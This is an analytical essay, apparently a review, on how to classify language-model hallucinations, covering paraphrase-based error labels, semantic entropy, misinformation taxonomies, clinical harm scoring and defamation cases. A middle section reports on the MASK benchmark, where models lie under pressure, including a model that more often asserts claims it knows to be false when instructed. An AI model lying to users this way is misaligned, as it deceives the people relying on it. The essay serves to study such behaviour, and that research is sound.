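Honest mistakes in a source are harder to classify. Suppose a medical guideline misprints a dose and a chatbot repeats it. The statement "the guideline recommends 50 mg" would be true, but "the correct dose is 50 mg" would be false, even though it is faithful to the guideline. An annotator checking answers against real-world facts should mark the second statement as a hallucination and record the guideline as its origin, so that whoever fixes the problem knows to correct the guideline and not the chatbot.

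## Testing whether the model could have answered correctly and whether it showed doubt

A model may be unable to give a correct answer even when that answer is in its training data. Researchers can test this without searching the data, by rewording the question several times and checking whether the model ever answers correctly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to label wrong answers. The labels also depend on whether the model ever expresses doubt, because a confident error gives readers no warning, as "I don't know" would.

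### Asking the same question again

Kim and colleagues start with a question that has a known answer and that the model got wrong. They ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, none of which adds a hint. They combine each paraphrase with three different instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only. No explanation.", and five settings for how the software picks each token. In one setting, it always takes the most probable token. In the other four, it picks at random, using one of two temperatures and one of two limits on how improbable a token may be. This gives up to 450 combinations per question.

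Every answer counts as correct, as an expression of uncertainty, or as a plain wrong answer. Expressed uncertainty includes declining to answer ("I don't know") and guessing with a warning ("I am not sure but maybe ..."). Kim and colleagues call any answer without such a phrase confident, whatever probability the model gave it. They then label the question:

- It is a **semantic illusion** if at least one of the answers is correct.
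- It is an **expressed uncertainty** if none is correct but at least one expresses doubt.
- It is a **confabulation** if all of them are wrong and none expresses doubt.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it means that patients fill gaps in their memory with false stories without intending to deceive.

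In the formal version, c₀ is the original prompt, V(Q) is the set of other conditions tried for question Q, and r(c) is the model's answer in condition c. If r(c₀) is correct, there is nothing to classify. Otherwise, with c ranging over c₀ and everything in V(Q):

Semantic illusion: ∃c: correct(r(c)) = 1

Expressed uncertainty: ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0, and ∃c: unc(r(c)) = 1

Confabulation: ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0 and unc(r(c)) = 0

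The symbol ∃ means "for at least one" and ∀ means "for every". The term unc is 1 if the answer expresses uncertainty and 0 if it doesn't.

Here are three constructed questions, each with the original prompt and three variants:

| Question (correct answer) | Original prompt | Reworded | Higher temperature | Allowed to say "I don't know" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which telescope took the first picture of an exoplanet? (Very Large Telescope) | Webb | Very Large Telescope | Webb | Webb | Semantic illusion |
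| Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature? (Jon Fosse) | Haruki Murakami | Haruki Murakami | Margaret Atwood | I don't know | Expressed uncertainty |
| When did the Webb telescope launch? (2021) | 2018 | 2019 | 2018 | 2020 | Confabulation |

The first question is a semantic illusion because the model answered it correctly once, even though it was wrong three times. The model never answered the second question correctly, so its single "I don't know" determines the label. The third question is a confabulation because the model never gave the correct launch date and never expressed doubt. The wrong year changed between answers, but that doesn't affect the label.

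### A label for the question and not the answer

In the second row, someone who asked the original question was told, without any sign of doubt, that Murakami had won. This fits Kim and colleagues' definition of a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. Yet their rule classifies the question as expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination, because of an answer that this person never saw. Conversely, if the model first replies "I don't know" and later gives the right name in response to a paraphrase, the rule classifies the question as a semantic illusion, and so a hallucination, although the model never stated anything false.

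Anyone classifying the answers that users received should therefore record whether each answer expressed doubt and, separately, whether asking the question again ever produced a correct answer.

The difference also affects how to interpret the study's most striking result. Kim and colleagues labelled the same wrong answers under two schemes. The first used three instructions that asked only for an answer, and the second added a fourth that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

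| Instructions tried | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three and one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Adding one sentence cut the share of questions on which the models never expressed doubt, however the researchers asked, to almost nothing. It didn't reduce confabulation in the original answers, which were as wrong and as confident as before, because the rule keeps the original prompt the same. The result is still useful because a developer can easily add the sentence to a prompt. But the figures don't show how reliably the sentence works, since one "I don't know" among many wrong answers is enough to count as expressing doubt. They also don't show how many correct answers would be lost.

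### Lucky guesses and the number of variants

Each extra variant of a question gives the model another chance to answer correctly. Testing more variants can therefore move a question from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never back. So Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model can't retrieve the answer.

Labels based on about ten paraphrases largely matched those based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, and 1 is perfect). The labels were also more consistent than the answers. Llama's answers had identical wording in only 34% of comparisons between conditions, but the labels agreed in 85%. Kim and colleagues recommend using about ten paraphrases and setting the software either to always pick the most probable token or to use a low temperature.

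A stable label can still be misleading, though. The typical semantic illusion was correct on few of its paraphrases: the median was 17% for one of the two models tested and 13% for the other. Kim and colleagues take even one correct answer as evidence that the model can reach the knowledge. To make sure that the paraphrases weren't giving the answer away, they compared the probability of the correct answer A after a paraphrase V with its probability after the original question Q:

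ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

The difference was close to zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. This is good evidence against hints, but it doesn't rule out lucky guesses. If a model has narrowed a launch date down to four years and picks one at random each time, its chance of missing the right year ten times in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The other 94% of such questions would count as semantic illusions, although the model never knew the year. Requiring a correct answer in at least half the variants would remove most of these guesses, but also most of the semantic illusions in the study.

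### Which errors the existing methods catch

Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, which have about 8 and 12 billion parameters. The models had to answer from memory questions taken from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with checkable answers. The methods had access only to the original questions, not to the paraphrases or the labels.

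Many of the methods estimate how uncertain a model is and treat high uncertainty as a warning of hallucination. These are the average results for that group:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Flagged errors corrected, answer-only instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
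| Flagged errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The difference in correction is large and hardly changes between the two schemes. The difference in detection is much less certain, because it appears only under the second scheme, where confabulations make up just 4% of wrong answers. Results also vary so much between methods that the standard deviation around the 50% is 34 percentage points.

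Methods that bring in outside knowledge did best on confabulations but corrected only about 20% of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the added text contains the missing fact. They advise trying a few paraphrases before building a retrieval system, since paraphrasing takes little effort and may show that the model can already produce the answer.

Semantic illusions are reported to be easier to correct, which may seem circular because the researchers define them as errors that asking again can correct. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were never given the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears with methods that don't use paraphrasing, such as those that work on the model's internal state. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't establish that the two types of error have different causes. A model that is right 15% of the time may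 be easier to push towards the correct answer than one that is never right, in which case the labels mark two ends of a scale.

Kim and colleagues' conclusion about detectors is weaker. The uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest hallucination scores to questions labelled expressed uncertainty. These scores averaged 0.61 and 0.57 under the two schemes, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for confabulations. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because an open "I don't know" is not a hallucination. But under the second scheme, at least 30 of the 32 percentage points in that group had moved there from confabulation. By the rule, the models had answered those original prompts wrongly and with no sign of doubt, so a detector is right to flag those answers.

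Kim and colleagues also found that different signals suit different errors. Hedging in the text worked best for detecting expressed uncertainty, disagreement between repeated answers for correcting semantic illusions, and signals from inside the model for detecting confabulations. Each group of methods has only two to four members, and some methods belong to more than one group.

The main limits are the small models and short questions. The labels also stabilized for three other open models, but the methods were tested only on Llama and Gemma. Leading models may behave differently, and models that know more are not necessarily more willing to admit ignorance. The article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, ranked first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models answer wrongly when they could decline. Long answers would also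 be harder to test, since each claim would need its own question and paraphrases.

### How researchers treat doubt

Kim and colleagues also examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the definitions as follows:

| What counts as a hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, confident or not | 40% |
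| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| A departure from a supplied source | 21% |
| An answer that contradicts itself | 4% |

Some of the sorting is debatable. HalluLens is in the first row, although it explicitly says that a factual error supported by the training data is not a hallucination. Still, 14 papers would have to change rows before most of the 91 required confidence, so the overall finding probably holds.

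They then surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, but respondents had little reason to understate how careful they had been. Nineteen also said that an important basis for classification is whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies one, which supports asking that question again even if the labels need refining.

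Separating out expressed uncertainty fits the general definition of a hallucination as a statement presented as fact. "I'm not sure, but maybe Murakami" is a wrong guess, but the model hasn't presented it as fact. Leaving such answers out of the hallucination count is reasonable as long as a report says how many there were. A model that declines every question would otherwise look flawless. (Many tests have the opposite fault and reward guessing.)

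### Two meanings of "confabulation"

An earlier paper uses the same word differently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choice of tokens. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford is an author of both papers, so the conflict isn't simply between rival groups.

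To find arbitrary answers, Farquhar and colleagues measure semantic entropy, which is how widely a model's answers vary in meaning:

1. They ask the model the same question ten times at a fairly high temperature.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. They calculate the entropy of the groups.

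SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over every group c

Here x is the question and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer to it falls in group c. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the answers. Using natural logarithms, the entropy would be 0 if all ten sotorasib answers agreed, 0.67 if six were for G12C and four for G12D, and 2.30 if all ten were different.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It identified the incorrect answer in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer 79% of the time. A version that treated every change of wording as a different answer did so 69% of the time. The models are old now, and the method can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. For example, when one model dated the launch of a British television service to "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others,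 the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

The measure can't detect a model that gives the same false answer every time, because the entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude such errors from their definition. They regard consistent mistakes learned from bad data, systematic failures of reasoning and lies told for a reward as separate problems that look alike. Kim and colleagues' definition includes consistent mistakes.

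| Pattern of answers | Kim and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then sometimes correct, with the same prompt | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |
| A different wrong answer each time, never any doubt | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time, never any doubt | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| Always wrong in one wording, correct in another | Semantic illusion | Depends on whether wording is an irrelevant detail |

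The sotorasib question belongs in the first row, so the standard example of a confabulation in one paper is a semantic illusion in the other. The definitions agree only on the second row. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes a likely example of that row. Someone asked a model three times for a person's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Three attempts are too few to rule out a correct answer or an "I don't know" on a later attempt.

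Other writers combine the two meanings. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* says that a model confabulates when it answers without enough knowledge, which makes its answers arbitrary or inconsistent. That is often true, but a model can lack the correct fact and still repeat one falsehood consistently, such as a popular myth from its training data. Kim and colleagues would call this a confabulation and suspect missing knowledge, but the better explanation is that the model learned the wrong thing.

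Consistent errors are also hard for models to recognize. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training examples, but on other subjects they mostly followed consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the rest. A model trained this way could report high confidence in a false answer just because it would give the same answer again.

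Neither definition matches the popular categories, since a wrong launch date and an invented court ruling could each be a confabulation under both. It is clearer to report how often the answer was correct when the question was asked again, whether the wrong answers agreed with each other, and whether any of them expressed doubt.

### Telling errors from lies

Asking again can also mislead when something in the prompt favours a falsehood. Suppose a company's instructions list a product's defects but tell a chatbot to assure customers that the product has none. The chatbot may repeat this assurance however a customer words the question. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, that would be a confabulation, which suggests missing knowledge, even though the correct information is in the prompt.

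*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model states under pressure with what it states otherwise. It defines lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone should believe the statement, and inaccuracy as the belief itself being false. Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs in the human sense, so the benchmark treats the answer a model gives consistently, when nothing encourages it to say anything else, as its belief.

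In the test, the researchers first give the model a realistic task that makes a false statement convenient, such as writing a press release. They then ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two related questions if it is a yes-or-no question. Finally, another model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. One of the facts is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

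| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest and accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | A lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest but inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | A lie, although the statement is true |

An ordinary hallucination belongs in the third row. The fourth row shows that a lie need not be a hallucination. If the model's answers to neutral questions disagree with one another, Ren and colleagues conclude that it has no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. Farquhar and colleagues' confabulations, in which the model's answers change from one attempt to the next, are therefore not lies by this test. When ChatGPT told Steven Schwartz that Varghese "does indeed exist", it would have been lying only if it consistently denied that the case existed when asked neutrally.

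In early 2025, ten prominent models lied on this test in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computation were more accurate but tended to lie more. Later models have done much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, gives honesty scores of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. The improvement hasn't been steady, though. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often complied with instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

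The score is the share of examples without a lie, so it also counts evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief. A model can therefore score high without nearly always telling the truth. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, evasive answers and cases without a belief make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model.

The benchmark can also miss lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the benchmark checks one chosen fact per example, while models often lie about something else in the same response. When another model read the whole exchange, it frequently found lies in responses the benchmark had labelled honest. The paper accepts that this matters less for comparing models, as Ren and colleagues mostly do, than for deciding whether a particular response was a lie.

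Lying is harder to define in role-play, because a model playing a character may say things that it would deny as an assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives researchers a fixed standard by measuring lying against the beliefs of the default assistant, so a statement can be a lie even when it suits the character. But if a user asks for a speech by a medieval astronomer and the model writes that the Sun circles the Earth, nobody is deceived, and the speech wouldn't be a lie under the usual definition, which requires an intent to be believed. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out obvious role-play.

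### The argument that it is all "bullshit"

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot's false statements are bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", that is, what he is up to. He need not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs about them, as a liar does.

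Hicks and colleagues argue that language models are bullshitting, because the models can't care about truth and their developers designed them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. Bullshitting here means producing such text without caring whether it is true. Hicks and colleagues also think the choice of word has practical effects, because descriptions of a technology shape what policymakers and the public expect of it. "Hallucination" suggests a system that normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

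One difficulty is that Frankfurt's bullshitter is trying to deceive someone, and Hicks and colleagues are "not confident" that chatbots have "any intentions at all", as quoted in their published correction. They respond by distinguishing two kinds of bullshitter and arguing that the models clearly meet at least one of the definitions, according to the abstract on LLRX. The argument is most convincing if indifference to truth is enough to make something a bullshitter.

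Ren and colleagues make a case against complete indifference to the truth. They cite evidence that a model which has stored a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, uses it consistently across different prompts, and they found that larger models answered neutral prompts more consistently. Hicks and colleagues could reply that having information about the truth is different from caring about it, since human bullshitters often know the facts. But the benchmark tests whether a model states one thing in response to a neutral prompt and the opposite under pressure. That pattern is closer to lying than to bullshit, and using a single word for all false output would hide the difference.

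Like Christopher Riesbeck's remark that generative models are "always hallucinating", the word "bullshit" also doesn't distinguish false answers from correct ones. Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense need not be false, so Bard's two correct answers about the Webb telescope would be bullshit just as much as its false one.

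## Recording audience, intent and harm separately from error

"Factual error" and "fabrication" describe how a statement departs from the facts, so an annotator can apply both labels with only the output and a reference source. Under most definitions, whether a chatbot's false answer is misinformation also depends on who read it, whether they believed it, and sometimes what somebody wanted them to believe. The annotator usually can't judge this because they don't know where the output went after it was generated.

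### Falsity, spread and intent

The broadest definition of misinformation, from Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy*, covers all false content, whether it comes from ignorance, an honest mistake or deliberate deception. Disinformation, meaning intentional falsehood, is then one kind of misinformation.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses intent to separate misinformation and disinformation into mutually exclusive categories. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) describes misinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading content that someone produces or spreads unintentionally, and disinformation as false or misleading information from an actor with "the explicit intent to deceive or cause harm to others".

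Other definitions depend on what the audience does. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks, once had an entry on overreliance, *LLM09*. The entry treated misinformation as a possible result of people or systems trusting a model's false output without checking it.

Hypothetical cases show how much these differences matter. Suppose a chatbot tells a driver that the town bridge is closed when it is open.

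- **Ignored:** The driver can see cars crossing the bridge and takes no notice.
- **Published:** A local news site copies the answer without checking it, and hundreds of people take a detour.
- **Propaganda:** A campaign worker who knows the bridge is open has a model write a post claiming that the mayor has closed it, and publishes the post.
- **Selective truth:** The same worker has a model list the five accidents on the bridge in the year since the mayor had it repaired. All five happened, but the list omits the twenty in the year before.

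| Case | Falsity alone (Shao) | Trust in false output (older OWASP) | Intent (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Misinformation | Not misinformation | Misinformation |
| Published | Misinformation | Misinformation | Misinformation |
| Propaganda | Misinformation, and also disinformation | Misinformation if readers believe it | Disinformation only |
| Selective truth | Neither, if each claim is checked by itself | Not misinformation, as nothing in it is false | Disinformation only |

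The chatbot's answer is word for word the same in the first two cases, so if only one is misinformation, the difference can't lie in the model's error. The propaganda post is false but follows the worker's instructions. Whether the model itself lied is a separate question. Someone measuring how often a model makes mistakes would want to exclude such posts, so they would need a record of what the user asked for.

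The selective list is the hardest case for the methods described so far. An annotator who splits it into claims would find five true ones and give it a perfect score. The annotator could add the implied claim that the repairs made the bridge more dangerous and mark it false, but would have to notice the implication and have the earlier accident figures to refute it.

### Shao's argument that hallucinations are distinct

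Shao argues that AI hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation, for a technical and a conceptual reason. The technical reason is that faults can pass through several layers of a system, like holes that line up in slices of Swiss cheese. The training data have gaps and biases, outsiders can't inspect the training process, and the filters applied afterwards miss subtle errors. The conceptual reason is that hallucinations involve the least human control. Shao arranges inaccuracies in a ring, with those that people initiate, by deliberate deception or flawed prompts, at the bottom. Falsehoods that well-meant guardrails produce by accident come next, and hallucinations are at the top.

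Shao therefore concludes that remedies such as fact-checking and accuracy nudges (prompts to consider whether something is true) are insufficient, because they are often based on the assumption that the communicator has intentions.

The ignored answer about the bridge fits this account well, since nobody meant to mislead the driver. The published answer fits less well, because an editor chose to print it and it then spread as a human mistake would. The ring shows how much control people had over producing a falsehood, but not how much they had over passing it on, although Shao lists the spread of hallucinations through groups as a research subject. The propaganda post belongs at the bottom of the ring. The selective list has no obvious place in it, because the ring arranges inaccuracies and every item on the list is accurate.

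The article is also inconsistent about its main claim. The introduction classifies hallucination as a form of misinformation, but the conclusion calls it "technically and conceptually different from misinformation". Only the first fits Shao's definition, which counts false information as misinformation regardless of intent. The conclusion most likely refers to *human* misinformation, which the middle of the article compares with hallucinations.

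The point about fact-checking seems overstated. A reporter who rings the council to ask whether a bridge is open gets the same answer whoever wrote the claim, and people who make honest mistakes don't intend to deceive either. Correcting a false claim is harder than checking it, because a chatbot may have repeated it in many private conversations, worded differently each time, whereas a newspaper can print a correction where its readers will see it. Shao makes the related point that hallucinated content may go unchallenged because it has no identifiable author. The article also suggests that a fluent, authoritative tone makes hallucinations persuasive, but rightly calls this speculative until somebody tests it.

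### News answers that fail without a false claim

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. Besides accuracy, they judged sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact, which a check for false claims leaves out.

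They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, for example because a citation was missing or didn't support the statement, and 20% had major inaccuracies. So at least 6% of the answers had both faults, and 25% had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy. Checking only for false statements would have missed the problems in that 25%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than its rivals, mostly because of poor sourcing.

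These are tags, so the overlap is not a problem. However, the ratings describe only the answers. An answer without a source may be entirely true, and the study did not test how many people such an answer would mislead. All four assistants have changed since the study.

### Three official and industry schemes

NIST, OWASP and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have each published a widely used list of AI risks, and each puts false answers in a different category.

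NIST lists twelve risks of generative AI. One is confabulation, which means confidently stated false content that may mislead users, and also includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts itself. Another is information integrity, which covers both misinformation and disinformation. The two overlap by design, since NIST considers unintentional misinformation a particular danger when it stems from confabulation. NIST openly names each risk after its outcome, its object or its source, so the list lacks the single basis of division that Frické's rules require, though this is acceptable for a checklist of risks to manage.

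A footnote in the same document suggests a possible grouping that fits poorly with NIST's own definition of information integrity. It puts confabulation under technical risks and information integrity under misuse by humans. Under NIST's definition, a chatbot's mistake that a newspaper innocently prints is an information integrity risk, even though the newspaper has not misused anything. NIST acknowledges in the footnote that some risks cut across its groups.

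OWASP's 2025 list for language models reverses the order of the popular guides. Its entry *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* makes misinformation the broad category and hallucination one of its main causes, alongside biased training data and incomplete information. Its examples of misinformation include "factual inaccuracies", such as the false information Air Canada's chatbot gave travellers, and "unsupported claims", such as the court cases ChatGPT invented. Two of the three popular categories therefore fall within the third. The entry replaced an older one on overreliance, which defined misinformation differently. Misinformation is now false or misleading output that "appears credible", and users' excessive trust is a related issue that makes it worse. The ignored answer about the bridge would not have been misinformation under the old entry but probably is under the new one.

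The MIT AI Risk Repository comes closest to keeping these questions separate. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, classified under two taxonomies. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The causal taxonomy records whether an AI or a human caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. However, the database effectively records intent twice, because the domains also separate false information that a system generates "inadvertently", which is classified under misinformation, from disinformation campaigns, which are classified under malicious actors.

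| | Unintended false answer | Deliberate falsehood | Users' misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Confabulation, and information integrity if it counts as misinformation | Information integrity | Human-AI configuration |
| OWASP (2025) | Misinformation | No place of its own in the entry | A related issue within misinformation |
| MIT | False or misleading information | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | Overreliance and unsafe use |

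An organization that reported "40 misinformation incidents" would mean something different under each scheme. Each scheme suits its publisher. OWASP, for example, writes for people who secure software, and it matters little to them whether a false answer was invented or copied. For classifying single outputs, it is better to leave "misinformation" out of the list of error types and separately record the things it combines: who received the output, whether anyone believed it or acted on it, whether a person meant to deceive and which person, and what harm followed or could have followed. Some of these facts will often be unknown and should be recorded that way.

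### Scoring severity apart from type

Medical researchers already record harm separately from error. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly varying the prompt or the sequence of steps, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

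The doctors found 191 sentences with hallucinations, or 1.47%, of four types:

- Fabrication (82 sentences) is information that the transcript does not contain.
- Negation (56) denies a clinically relevant fact, as when a note records no allergies after the patient has named one.
- Contextual errors (33) mix up unrelated topics.
- Causality errors (20) give a cause for a condition that nobody in the consultation gave.

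Separately, the doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. They rated 84 of the 191 hallucinated sentences (44%) as major. They also found that the notes left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true of individual errors, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a patient would have been more at risk from omissions. The popular list has no category for omissions because they aren't statements.

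For major errors the researchers added a finer scale, adapted from the assessment of medical devices:

| Level | If one patient is affected | If several are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | – | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity |
| Major | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity | Severe injury with quick recovery; severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slow recovery; significant psychological trauma |
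| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery; upset or inconvenience |
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery; upset or inconvenience | – |

They combine this severity level with the likelihood of the error, in five bands from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%), to estimate risk. "Major" and "minor" mean different things on the two scales. Severity can't be a type of error, because the same injury moves up a level in the table when it happens to more than one patient. A wrong dose is the same mistake whether it appears in one person's note or in a leaflet, even though the audiences differ.

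These ratings all measure potential harm, since the consultations were staged and nobody received treatment. The 1.47% figure is an average over good and bad designs. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, and the 25 resulting notes contained 25 major hallucinations, while the best prompts produced one or two. In another, clinicians wrote the notes themselves and hallucinated slightly more than the model, though they omitted less. The researchers tested only GPT-4. They all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts.

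Type and severity may still be related. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied the same two-level test in a Japanese hospital and found that five of six fabrications were major, compared with five of twelve contextual errors. With only 19 hallucinations in total, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers could make this comparison only because they had recorded type and severity separately. If larger samples confirm the pattern, a reviewer with little time should look for fabrications first.

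Other clinical studies use different scales. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covers summaries of 100 emergency visits and counts inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, much as the popular list separates factual errors from fabrications. GPT-4's summaries had inaccuracies in 10% of cases, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. Reviewers rated potential harm on a separate scale, up to 7. The average score was 0.57, and three errors scored 4 ("Potential for permanent harm") or more. A reader who saw only the 42% hallucination rate could think the summaries were much more dangerous than the reviewers judged them to be.

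*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports ratings of 356 notes that software drafted by listening to patients' visits. Hallucinations appeared in fewer notes than omissions did (41 against 64), but slightly more notes had hallucinations rated serious, meaning 4 or 5 out of 5 (nine against seven). In Asgari and colleagues' study, omissions were more common and also accounted for more of the serious errors. The two studies tested different systems and used different thresholds for "serious", so neither settles which error is worse in general.

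*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* classifies each problem in a text for cancer patients separately by error type (four types), scope (internal or external) and severity (three levels). The researchers also object to counting every addition to the source as an error, since patients need explanations that the doctors' document leaves out.

In September 2026, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* reported on a study of a tool that summarizes patients' records in a system of seven hospitals. Researchers developed an automatic detector on 30 of the tool's 706 summaries, validated it on five, and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 small units of information in those 671 summaries as hallucinations. A hospital can use that rate to estimate how often the tool hallucinates, but not how severe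 the hallucinations are.

Yesil Science describes this as nearly one in eight facts being "fabricated", but a flagged unit could equally be a wrong detail about a real test or illness. Its account doesn't break down the roughly 4,770 flagged units by type or rate their severity, so they could be mostly trivial or mostly dangerous. The detector had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 units in the validation set, but those units came from only five summaries. Perhaps more worrying, the tool drew on an average of 5.8% of a patient's available notes, which could lead to omissions that a hallucination rate doesn't measure.

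In the study's survey of clinicians, the tool's audience, 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. These clinicians are more likely than colleagues who check to let a false statement affect a patient's treatment, so the same 11.79% would be more dangerous in a hospital with more of them.

### What courts ask about a false statement

Defamation law has long separated these questions, because a false statement about someone is not enough to win a case. In 2023 the American journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organization. After several failed attempts, it produced a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation (Tedone, 2026, *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*). Walters had nothing to do with the suit.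 He sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

Nobody claimed that the accusation was true. OpenAI argued early on that a chatbot's output isn't a publication, but the judge refused to dismiss the case and didn't explain why, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Her later judgment for OpenAI rested on three independent reasons. First, the test in Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably take the statement to describe "actual facts", and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT might be wrong, and established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false. Second, the judge found neither negligence nor actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility (reported in ABA Journal). Third, Walters had no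 damages to recover.

A Munich court reached the opposite result on 28 May 2026. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), Google's AI Overviews had said that a publishing house ran subscription scams and operated under changing names. The text appeared when people searched for the publisher along with words such as "scam". Other overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with something "dubious", according to PPC Land's (2026) translation of the judgment, so Google's system may have mixed up two similar names.

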